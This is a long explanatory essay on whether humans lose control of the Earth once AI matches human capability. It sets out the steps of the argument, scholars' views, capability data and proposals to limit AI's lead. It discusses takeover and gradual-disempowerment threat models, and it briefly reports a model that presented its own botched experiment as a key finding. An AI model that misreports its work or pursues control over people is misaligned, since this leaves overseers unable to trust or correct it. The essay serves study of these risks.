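# The irreversible turning point argument: human control of the Earth once AI is as capable as people

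## The argument and its terms

The irreversible turning point argument concerns what happens to human control of the Earth once artificial intelligence is as capable as people are. Its conclusion is that people will lose that control for good, whether or not any person or machine sets out to take it from them. The reasoning runs in five steps:

1. Humans dominate the Earth because they have a capability advantage over everything else on it.
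2. AI will match or exceed humans in the capabilities that make up this advantage.
3. From then on, human control will rest only on inertia, meaning law, property, office and habit.
4. Inertia with no advantage behind it wears away, or someone or something can override it.
5. Those who lack the advantage cannot win back what they have lost.

Step 3 follows from the first two only with the further assumption that nothing except the advantage and inertia sustains human control. Human control could also last because firms, states and AI systems still need human work and cooperation, or because developers' attempts to train AI to obey succeed. Step 4 also has a gap, because showing that inertia can fail does not show that it will. A rule that nobody has a reason to break may last a long time even if nobody has the strength to enforce it, so something has to disrupt the inertia, and the five steps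 don't specify what. Competition between firms would be enough, as would people using AI against other people, or AI systems with aims of their own.

### An owner whose firm runs without people

Suppose a woman owns a shipping company outright and AI systems run all of it. They plan the routes, steer the ships, bargain with ports and insurers, keep the books and write the monthly summary she reads. She could in principle bring back human managers, but it would cost her money. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, a podcast interview, describes an economy in which all-AI companies work faster and more cheaply than companies that rely on human decisions, and gradually drive them out of business.

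A *capability advantage* means being better than a rival at the tasks that decide who gets their way. In shipping, these include bargaining, planning and spotting false accounts, followed by litigation and, as a last resort, force. The owner of a shipping company never had to be the best at these tasks herself. While the best auditors, lawyers and engineers were human, she could hire them and rely on their advantage.

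*Parity* is the point at which AI matches humans at a stated range of tasks. The range must be stated because AI might plan routes better than any person years before it can repair an engine at sea or win over a hostile judge. How wide a range step 2 requires is unsettled, but it is probably narrower than "everything". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines a "capability-control gap" as the capability of AI at a given time minus the combined capacity of developers, governments and technical systems to understand, monitor and interrupt what AI does. On this account, control can be inadequate even if AI does not surpass humans in every domain. An AI that can outbargain the owner and keep books she cannot follow may be beyond her control even if it still needs a human mechanic. A widening gap does not by itself prove that control is inadequate, and the gap is more a concept than a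 measurement.

Step 2 also assumes that humans stay roughly as they are. In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding points out that "a future dominated by AI" could include one where people remain in power but alter their brains with gene technologies and implants until most of their intelligence counts as artificial.

*Formal authority* is the recognised right to decide, whether or not its holder can enforce it. The owner has all of it. She may sell the ships, replace the software or wind up the company, and any court would back her. *Effective control* is the power to change what happens in practice, even against opposition. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) defines control in a similar and demanding way. Identifiable people or institutions must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action while that can still alter the outcome. Being able to warn, audit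 or recommend is not enough.

Suppose the owner orders the fleet to stop calling at a port where she suspects forced labour. With effective control, she can find out whether the ships still call there, overrule objections and have the order carried out before the company signs next season's contracts. Without it, she may receive four hundred pages of plausible objections that she cannot check, and let the matter drop. She can lack effective control even though nobody has disobeyed her and she still owns everything she owned before.

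*Inertia* is the persistence of formal authority through law, habit and shared expectation after the advantage that supported it is gone. The bank honours the owner's signature because it always has, and because it expects the port, the insurer and the court to do the same. Such expectations can be durable, but according to step 3, the owner's authority would depend on them alone.

### Who supplied which step

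No single author seems to have made the whole argument. Its parts come from people writing over about seventy-five years, often for other purposes.

The mathematician Alan Turing supplied step 2 and moved almost directly from it to the conclusion. In "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", a talk from about 1951, he supposed that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another. At some stage, he concluded, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). In a BBC broadcast of 1951, he allowed that people might instead keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. In these passages he does not explain how machines that outthink people would come to rule them, and scholars still disagree about how far he was joking.

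The standard form of step 1 comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) traces human dominance to capabilities of the brain that other animals lack. The fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and he argues that the fate of humankind would likewise depend on a machine superintelligence. The human advantage he describes is collective. People think abstractly, communicate complex thoughts and accumulate knowledge over generations, which he says led to better technology and denser populations, and so to more ideas.

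This comparison is often called the gorilla problem. Campanella (2024) notes a difference between the two cases: the ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise to the human line by chance, whereas people are building machines to outsmart them by design. Being the designers also gives people some say over the result, and Bostrom himself counts the first move as humanity's one advantage. The comparison shows how a species can lose control over what happens to it without anyone wishing it harm, since people who clear a forest for farmland may have nothing against the gorillas in it. It helps much less with the middle of the argument, because gorillas never had companies or laws, and so their history gives no evidence of how long the inertia of such institutions lasts.

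A recent popular version of steps 1 and 2 uses an analogy with pets. Smith (2026), in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, observes that people generally keep animals smaller and weaker than themselves, which they can restrain if they must, and warns that from now on everyone will be "sleeping next to a tiger". The image does not quite fit the turning point argument, because a tiger is dangerous in that it might attack, and the argument does not depend on an attack.

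The AI researcher Paul Christiano makes a claim close to step 3 in *Three impacts of machine intelligence* (2014). He expects economic growth to speed up at least tenfold and human wages to fall very far. His third impact, which he considers more speculative, is that human values will no longer be the only thing shaping the future. Once machines produce most of what is valuable, he writes, the main reason any of that value will go to people, in the optimistic scenario, is that they own some of the machines. Those people would be in the same position as the shipping owner.

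Christiano's own example is PepsiCo. The company stays at the mercy of human interests today because it consists of humans working together, whom the law binds to serve other humans. An automated PepsiCo could pursue profit in ways that are useful to society while its goal is worthless in itself. People might try to keep hold of such firms by managing them through ever more elaborate assistants, but Christiano doubts that this would scale. In his picture, fewer than half of the world's 7 billion people try to oversee machines that do as much as 7 trillion knowledge workers would, and later as much as 70 trillion. Even if every one of the 7 billion took part, each would have a thousand workers to direct in the first case and ten thousand in the second, and the workers would be better planners than the manager. The AI systems that people left alone would then outnumber and outperform the ones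 under close management. (Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, also raises the matter of numbers: AI systems might come to outnumber people simply by being in their phones, computers, televisions and cars.)

Christiano does not give the rest of the argument. He thought people were more likely to prevent this third impact than either of the other two by coordinating, through regulation or among researchers.

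The closest existing version is AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, which Katja Grace wrote in 2024 with contributions from Nathan Young and Josh Hart ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). It also has five steps. First, AI systems become much more competent than humans at making decisions. Second, people therefore hand most decisions to them wherever competence matters. Third, the systems can often take further decisions that nobody handed over, because better judgement lets them manipulate situations. Fourth, with AI making most decisions, humans lose control of the future. Fifth, the future is then bad by human values. The systems' advantage could be better thinking, but lower cost or greater speed might also be enough.

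Unlike the turning point argument, this one ends with a judgement about how good the future will be and has no step about irreversibility. The two are otherwise similar, and one of the quotations AI Impacts collects describes a situation like the shipping owner's. In it, the researcher Ajeya Cotra imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Although he has complete formal authority, he has no adult allies and cannot tell from interviews or work trials which applicant has his interests at heart.

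AI Impacts lists one key counterargument, which is that people do not generally seem to lose power by possessing software that is far superior to them, even when it makes many "decisions" in carrying out their will. This deserves more weight than the brief entry gives it. For example, a program that plans routes better than any navigator makes a shipowner more powerful. But in cases like that, people still choose the aim, can tell a good result from a bad one, and do the rest of the work. Being worse than software at one task has been harmless under those conditions. Past software offers little evidence about whether it would still be harmless for an owner to be worse than software at every task she uses to check on her firm.

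For step 4 there is a formal model. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, treats humans and AI as two parties dividing one unit of resources. Let *h* be the share people need in order to be as well off as they were before AI. Let θ be the fraction of its full productivity that the AI would keep without human help, and γ the damage people could do to it if bargaining broke down, as a fraction of its maximum output. If the AI does not care about people at all, it will accept a bargain that leaves them better off than before only if

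*h* < (1 − θ) + γ.

The first term on the right is the AI's dependence on people, and the second is their power to damage it. Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands. In the model's standard case, people then need a quarter of the total. Trade alone can secure that share as long as the AI would lose more than a quarter of its productivity without people, and a quarter is also enough to sustain human labour and institutions. Once the AI would lose nothing without them, people have only the threat of damage, which shrinks relative to the AI's output as that output grows. Damage equal to 30 percent of the AI's output would equal only 3 percent after a tenfold increase in output.

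The model supports step 4 but casts doubt on step 1. When people rely on trade alone, the condition depends on the AI's independence from them and not on its capability, so people can survive being outclassed as long as the AI still needs them. Mohseni also assumes, rather than derives, that human leverage falls as AI grows more capable. The model mainly measures how well off people are, which is different from how much control they have. A further result shows that people who value being able to correct the AI end up better off than before only if the AI cares enough about them to accept correction.

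Step 5 has the least support. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes an "irreversible entanglement", in which nobody can separate essential infrastructure and markets from AI without risking collapse, and people lose the skills they would need to regain control. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which normal institutional processes cannot restore eroded human capacities. Rebuilding them would take such large and sustained investment, in direct competition with AI systems, that no institution would find it rational. Both papers describe a reversal that would be extremely difficult, which is a weaker claim than step 5 makes. Whether there are true points of no return needs separate argument.

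No published text seems to use the exact phrase "irreversible turning point" for this argument. Bengio (2026), in *AI Is at a Turning Point*, warns that recent cybersecurity incidents were a preview of losing control of AI, but this warning is about control of particular systems, not of the Earth. Marshall (2026), in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, comes closer in substance, warning that key decisions across global society could soon pass from humans to machines.

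### Losing control without a seizure

Many discussions of AI risk centre on a takeover. According to AI Impacts, that scenario requires AI systems that have goals different from those of humans and that are each more capable than a person at many valuable tasks, including strategy. These systems might devise a plan to destroy humanity straight away, or they might accumulate social and economic power over a long period. The turning point argument does not require a conflict of goals, and it includes no claim about speed.

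A sudden loss of control happens through a short run of events. The shipping owner might find one morning that her passwords fail and her ships are heading somewhere she did not send them. In a gradual loss, the episode with the port recurs for twenty years. Each time she gives way for what looks like a good reason, and eventually she stops issuing orders. She could go to court the same day after a sudden loss, but after a gradual one she has no complaint to bring, because her formal authority is intact and nobody has wronged her.

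Christiano expected the change to come in this second way, without discrete jumps. *Superintelligence Strategy* likewise traces AI's power to competition, in which those without the technology fall behind those who use it, and not to "any outright seizure." People might also give up control deliberately. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports that many people in San Francisco see "handover" as one of the better outcomes. In this scenario, humanity cedes the direction of its future to a godlike AI, assumed to be benevolent, and lives on in comfort. A man building AI at one of the big laboratories told her he could not see any other option once superintelligence exists.

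In all these cases, people no longer have an advantage over AI that they could use to regain control. If they kept one, they could reverse a slow drift or a handover they had come to regret. The argument therefore covers far more futures than the takeover scenario does, but its conclusion is less alarming, because people who have lost control may still live well.

### Which step each reply denies

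Jan Kulveit and his colleagues' 2025 work on gradual disempowerment gives reason to doubt step 1. They argue that societies have served people because they needed human participation, and that being the most capable agents matters only as far as it sustains that need. Those who expect people always to do some things better than machines reject step 2. Researchers who hope to build AI that reliably obeys deny step 3, because human control would then rest on obedience as well as inertia. The economist Robin Hanson and others who trust in law and property deny step 4, expecting people to live on what they own under a law that all parties accept. Anyone who thinks that people can keep the means to halt AI systems after parity, or to penalize defiance, denies step 5.

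## Which human advantages support control today, and which AI is removing

The human advantage in step 1 could be that one human mind outclasses one animal's or, as in Bostrom's account, that millions of people working together with inherited knowledge and tools outclass everything else. The difference matters for step 2, because an AI that outthinks any single person has not yet matched a civilisation.

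### What made people dominant

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich defends the collective explanation in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He notes that clever people often die when they have to rely on their own intelligence in an unfamiliar place. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food at Cooper Creek, in the Australian interior, and turned to nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate. They did not know how to prepare it. Badly prepared nardoo destroys vitamin B1, which is probably why both men wasted away while eating plenty of it. The Yandruwandha had a recipe that had taken generations to work out, and were no more intelligent than the explorers. Henrich also cites tests in which two-and-a-half-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees at judging space, quantity and cause, and far better at learning from others.

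Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, applies the same idea to AI. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in 21st-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can summon drinks from across the oceans. Nearly all of Bob's power comes from what other people discovered, built and organised, and a modern genius lives much as Bob does. On this view an AI that is merely as clever as a person, with no society behind it, is in Alice's position. Nor should anyone expect an AI somewhat cleverer than a person to invent better weapons than a state can. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, and the arrival of the mathematician John von Neumann did not reduce it to an afternoon. Elephants are cleverer than gnats, Grace adds, and do not rule them. (Elephants and gnats hardly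 compete for anything, though, so the example counts against raw intelligence more than against an advantage at the tasks that decide who gets their way.)

All this weakens the popular picture of a single machine that passes human level and leaves everyone behind, but it weakens step 2 much less. AI systems already absorb a large part of what humanity has written down, and many copies of one system can work together, so AI can have a collective too. Grace herself guesses that AI would be better than people at both using shared knowledge and coordinating. If so, AI would be in a stronger position than a comparison of individual minds implies.

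Her point about standing is harder to answer. What people can get from a society depends on their jobs, money, rights and allies. AI systems have these only as far as people grant them, and an AI does not grow richer by being good at its work as long as its owner collects the proceeds. Some of the human advantage therefore comes from standing, which intelligence does not automatically overcome. But standing is very close to inertia. Refusing permission would matter little if people could not stop an AI that acquired money or allies without it.

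### Who directs the tools

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw an optimistic conclusion from the same history. They focus on power, the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. They argue that technology has greatly increased human power over thousands of years, while human biology has barely changed. By that measure, people today are already superintelligent compared with their pre-technological ancestors, and AI would be another technology that increases its users' power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect human work to consist increasingly of specifying what AI should do and monitoring it. They also doubt that AI will do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests.

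If they are right, comparing AI with unaided humans is misleading, because the humans will have AI too. Grace's example is an AI system that makes art. It would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but hardly faster than one in late 2022, who had image generators.

A pilot study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows people gaining in this way. In the study, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned each of them to work with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

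As with the shipowner's route-planning program, people here had set the goal and could check the result. The obvious reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that better AI strengthens people only under these conditions. *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's long essay *Keep The Future Human*, describes how these conditions might stop holding ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence). In its example, a chief executive whose rivals use AI aides has to use one too. The aide also advises her on what to do next, and its advice is so consistently good that eventually she only clicks "yes, go ahead".

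In chess, people no longer add anything to what a program can do alone. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, observes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that a human with a chess program can still draw against a program playing alone, provided the human defers to the program on every move. But chess has a fixed aim and a clear result, and running a company or a ministry has neither. Grace also thinks that an AI acting on its own would gain most over a person with tools at brief, fast tasks. For a large decision made once, it is worth a person's time to use the tools. The disagreement is therefore about how much people still add to long and important work, and how long they will keep adding it. The answer differs from one human advantage to another.

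### Thinking

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has compared AI models with its own staff. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a test of six models on 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch graded the results by hand against the standard it applies to employees, and a score of 100 percent would mean that it could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models averaged 65 percent in October. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers a repeat of the exercise in November with newer models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 82 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. None of the six models met the employee standard on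 any task.

The models may be meeting the easier requirements, so these percentages do not measure the distance left to automation. The mistakes are more informative. Hong and colleagues report that when GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it limited their text so tightly that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. In the November round, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. But Epoch had to drop one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try.

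METR has found a similar pattern. In November 2026 it added longer and more open-ended tasks to its "time horizon" measure, which rates models by how long a person would need to do the tasks they can complete (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because models are trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. It works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to show.

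*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports an even lower result, with the best model scoring 12 percent on a benchmark of expert tasks in fields including law, finance and chip design. But people can also fail a sufficiently hard test, so this is weaker evidence of a human advantage than Epoch's comparison with its own standard for staff.

People still have better judgement than AI. They are better at choosing what to work on, noticing when a striking result comes from a faulty set-up, and telling good work from bad when no computer can check it. People need these abilities to direct an AI and catch its mistakes, so judgement matters more for control than coding skill does.

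### How long judgement may last

No one has measured how fast AI is gaining judgement. The most thorough measurement of its progress on well-specified tasks is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate on the index behind this conclusion is 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research.

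The result is less certain than it looks. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the analysis of bottlenecks is among the redacted parts ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI).

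Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would imply for Anthropic's researchers. (She took no part in the assessment.) Models improve because training uses more computing power and because researchers find better algorithms. Let *c* and *a* be the rates at which computing power and algorithms used to add to progress. If total progress doubles while computing power grows as before, algorithms must now supply 2(*c* + *a*) − *c*, which is

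2 + *c*/*a*

times what they supplied before. If the two used to contribute equally, the pace of algorithmic discovery has tripled. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. In the simple model Cotra uses, labour and experiments matter about equally, so discovery speeds up only with the square root of labour. Making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Because the easy ideas also run out sooner, she arrives at roughly ten times, as if every researcher did ten days' work each day. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve. It may be lower, because Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithms have dominated the recent growth in capabilities. That would make *c*/*a* small, and the starting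 figure nearer four than nine.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks forecasts built on benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do at work. He compared an extrapolation from benchmark scores with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside the two companies. The extrapolation implied that the best models of September 2026 would have an 80 percent chance of completing a task that takes a person 26.7 hours. OpenAI's central estimate from its own work was about 12 minutes, 133 times shorter. Naam used hardly any data from Anthropic, which has not published the same detail, and he answers critics who suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead.

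Both findings can be true, because AI may be speeding up research a great deal while still needing a person to step in every few minutes. METR (2026) thought it unlikely, though it was uncertain, that Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, could fully automate AI research. How soon the person becomes unnecessary depends on whether progress on tasks with checkable results carries over to judgement, and there is little evidence so far either way.

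Cotra, again in Planned Obsolescence, proposes measuring this change by how far a sector's output would fall if nobody could work in it. Farming output would fall by 100 percent today, because farm machinery still needs people. AI reaches *adequacy* when output would no longer drop to zero. It reaches what she calls *parity* when losing the AI would slow the sector more than losing the people, even if people were still better at many of the tasks. This is a looser standard than matching people at a stated range of tasks. AI reaches *supremacy* when output would rise without the people. For AI research, Cotra expected adequacy within a couple of years and would not have been shocked if it had already arrived. She thought her version of parity could follow a couple of years later, and supremacy a year after that.

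### Numbers and price

AI systems can take over a job without doing it better than people, if they are cheap or plentiful enough. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives Epoch's upper estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) could soon exist if they run on cheap models. That is about one agent for every four people, though far fewer than the trillions Christiano imagined. Agents don't sleep, and new ones are made by copying existing ones, whereas a new engineer takes more than twenty years to raise and train.

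AI prices are also falling quickly. Epoch estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped about thirteenfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 with AI this year would cost about $77 next year. If a person charges $100 for the same task, companies would switch to AI within a year even if it got no better at the task.

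People keep their economic advantage mainly where mistakes are costly. A report that meets 65 percent of Epoch's requirements may be useful, but Hong and colleagues point out that someone still has to find and fix each error. As long as this takes less time than doing the work from scratch, a company benefits from having both the AI and the person. Once the AI's output reliably passes, the person adds only cost, and the company hands over the task, as Epoch partly did with its charts. People therefore stop being competitive one task at a time, as each task stops needing their judgement. Grace adds that this may be delayed because employers who cannot tell what an AI system's aims are have reason to prefer people with tools, even where the AI performs just as well.

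### Work in the physical world

AI depends on people for physical work, since software cannot splice a cable or replace a transformer, and the computers it runs on wear out. In Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, Cotra defined a milestone that would mark the end of this dependence. *Self-sufficient AI* is a population of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots that sustain it, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. Being able to run the power plants is not enough to meet the definition, because if people were still running them, the AI population might not survive those people's deaths. Cotra expected companies to start using such abilities within a couple of years of acquiring them, because the AI industry was eager to automate itself and regulators did not watch it closely. She thought self-sufficient AI might exist within five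 years, and was more likely than not within ten.

Supremacy in AI production would come later, when the whole chain that makes and runs AI, from mines to data centres, would produce more with no people in it. Cotra reasons that such AI would also outdo people at practically any physical goal whose success an outsider could verify, such as mining ore or blowing something up. Every country would then depend on a fully automated military, and she thinks AI systems could trivially take over the world if they wanted to.

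The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, thinks Cotra's timetable is much too short. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra again said that self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years. His median forecast was fifty years, with a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

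Cotra and Lee differ first over what holds humanoid robots back. Factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of them a year, and Cotra thinks they are of little use mainly because the software is not good enough, in which case better AI would make a large stock of robots useful at once. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has a great many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it, and a human body lasts for decades and heals. No business can afford a robot that goes back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out.

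Lee also draws on his experience of reporting on Starship, a company whose delivery robots already worked well in about 2020. He wrote then that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company is far bigger, but its robots are still not everywhere. He therefore expects ten to twenty years to pass between a convincing humanoid prototype and the hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable machines needed to replace human workers. In the meantime, he thinks, it will be cheaper for most jobs to use a specialised machine that does 95 to 99 percent of the work and a person who does the rest. That person would have to be on site, for example at the mine in Chile.

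Lee and Cotra also disagree about tacit knowledge, which people have but textbooks lack. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and manuals behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable to do so when the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC cannot make chips as fast as AI companies want them. She also expects AI to become good enough at learning that it can work out the rest by trial and error. She doesn't rule out that a superintelligent system could do without robots, by directing laboratory work to develop tiny machines that copy themselves as bacteria do. Lee accepts that enough clever AI would probably figure something out, but thinks it could take decades.

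Recent tests of robots support Cotra on the software. She had said that a stall in general-purpose robotics would lengthen her forecast, and there has been no stall. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that a humanoid running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success, in a proof of concept. Even language models that weren't designed for robots can now control one to some extent. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave them ten tasks with a simulated humanoid, and the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Neither result bears on cost, repair or durability, which are Lee's main reasons for his longer forecast, so they weaken that forecast less than his remarks about current robots might suggest.

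Lee and Cotra agree that an AI could in theory run a whole society before robots can do everything, by directing people who wear cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more earlier. Cotra asks whether only thousands of such people might be enough. Lee puts the number much higher, perhaps in the tens of millions, because the odd jobs that robots can't do are scattered across the world. Cotra likewise guesses that today's AI would need tens of millions. If the number fell to a few thousand, AI systems could rely on a small group of willing or coerced people. Everyone else's ability to do physical work would then no longer protect them.

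### Chips and electricity

People still build, own and guard the chips and power stations that AI needs. Turing's idea of turning off the power at strategic moments relied on this. But it is an advantage for certain people more than for people in general. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but according to Stewart, trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips there through Malaysia. Epoch found that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. A government that controls the supply of chips can use that control against a rival as easily as against an AI system, so the rival has a strong reason to escape it.

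Owning chips gives people formal authority, which might last long after any human advantage had gone. Ownership gives effective control because the people who staff the factories, substations and data centres could stop work. Staff will keep this ability for about as long as AI needs them for physical work. They could lose it sooner if AI systems managed the sites and staff could not tell which instructions mattered.

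AI has already taken much of the human advantage at checkable mental tasks and is quickly taking the advantages of numbers and price. People still have the advantage in judgement, manual work and knowledge of how particular machines behave, and they still control chips and electricity. They will probably lose the advantage in judgement first, since AI can improve at it without anyone building a factory. AI would then be better at deciding what to do but still need people to do it, possibly for a long time. Step 2 would come true in stages, and people could lose the ability to check decisions well before they lost the ability to stop work.

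### Proposals to keep AI's lead small

Governments and companies could also choose to keep the remaining advantages. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

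Under this proposal, AI would still overtake people. Altman and Brockman want to control the size of its lead, so that methods of supervision can keep up. If this worked, human control would depend on the safeguards, and step 2 would come true anyway.

Any such limit needs a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which is a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability for each possible next token. If *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

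perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity is easy to compute and does not depend on anyone's choice of tasks, but it is not a useful way to compare models with people. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that even fairly small models of that time predicted the next token better than people did, although those models were far less capable than people at practical work such as running a shop.

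Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is serious because reinforcement learning makes a model better at completing tasks, but not necessarily at predicting text. A company at its limit could therefore keep building more capable agents without changing its perplexity. An agreement would also have to bind many companies. Mantell and Stewart report that the best model with freely downloadable weights is only six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity. If only the leaders stopped, the limit might hold for less than a year.

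Aguirre proposes a different limit in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), which argues against building AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He would allow systems that lack at least one of the three, such as a program that predicts protein shapes very well and does nothing else, or a knowledgeable assistant that takes no action by itself. A person using these tools still has to decide what to do next, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to strengthen people under that condition.

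He defends the rule mostly by arguing against the alternatives. In Keep The Future Human he lists four ways the race to build such AI could end. The racers could stop, by agreement or because someone forces them to. One of them could win and prevent the others from continuing. They could destroy each other's capacity to race. Or several could reach superintelligence at about the same time. He thinks a clear lead for one country would tempt its nuclear-armed rivals to attack, and that several racers moving as fast as they can would lose control of what they built. He therefore favors stopping. But he also says that companies and armies hand decisions to autonomous AI because they would be at a disadvantage if they didn't. A country that followed the rule while others ignored it would face the same disadvantage, and he offers no way to make the rule attractive to that country.

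Aguirre proposed a legal cap of 10²⁷ computing operations per training run, because regulators can count operations far more easily than they can measure autonomy. Enforcement has become harder since then. Kaplan disclosed in December that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Aguirre's cap, more than ten times higher, would not have stopped any of those. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap as algorithms improved, or find a way to measure autonomy and generality directly.

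## How power outlasts the strength behind it

If AI does overtake people, then by step 3 only inertia would keep humans in control. But inertia can preserve power for a long time. Rulers have always been weaker than the people they ruled, and some dynasties kept their thrones for centuries after losing what strength they had.

### Obedience as a matter of opinion

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), asked how the few govern the many so easily. "Force is always on the side of the governed", he wrote, so rulers have only opinion to support them. A sultan of Egypt might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead his soldiers "like men, by their opinion".

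Hume had three opinions in mind. People may think that government benefits them, and that the one they have is as good as any they could easily get. They may also think that their rulers have a right to rule, mostly because the arrangement is old, and that owners have a right to what they own. A bank that honours the shipping owner's signature acts on the third opinion, which does not require her to be good at shipping. The first opinion is harder to sustain, because once the firm would run better without her decisions, hardly anyone but the owner gains from obeying them.

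Hume argued that fear cannot take the place of opinion, because one man can overpower only a few people by his own strength. Subjects fear a tyrant only because they expect others to carry out his orders. If so, authority can collapse quickly, since people who obey because others do will stop when the others stop. On 21 December 1989 a crowd in Bucharest jeered the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu during a speech. The army changed sides the next day, and a firing squad shot him on Christmas Day.

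Hume's account weakens step 4, because it implies that rule by the weaker party is normal. But in all his examples, the people who held the opinions also had the force. A bank clerk's respect for property protects the shipping owner because clerks, judges and police officers enforce her property rights. If AI systems did that work instead, her position would depend on how they were disposed to act, or on the opinions of the few people who commanded them.

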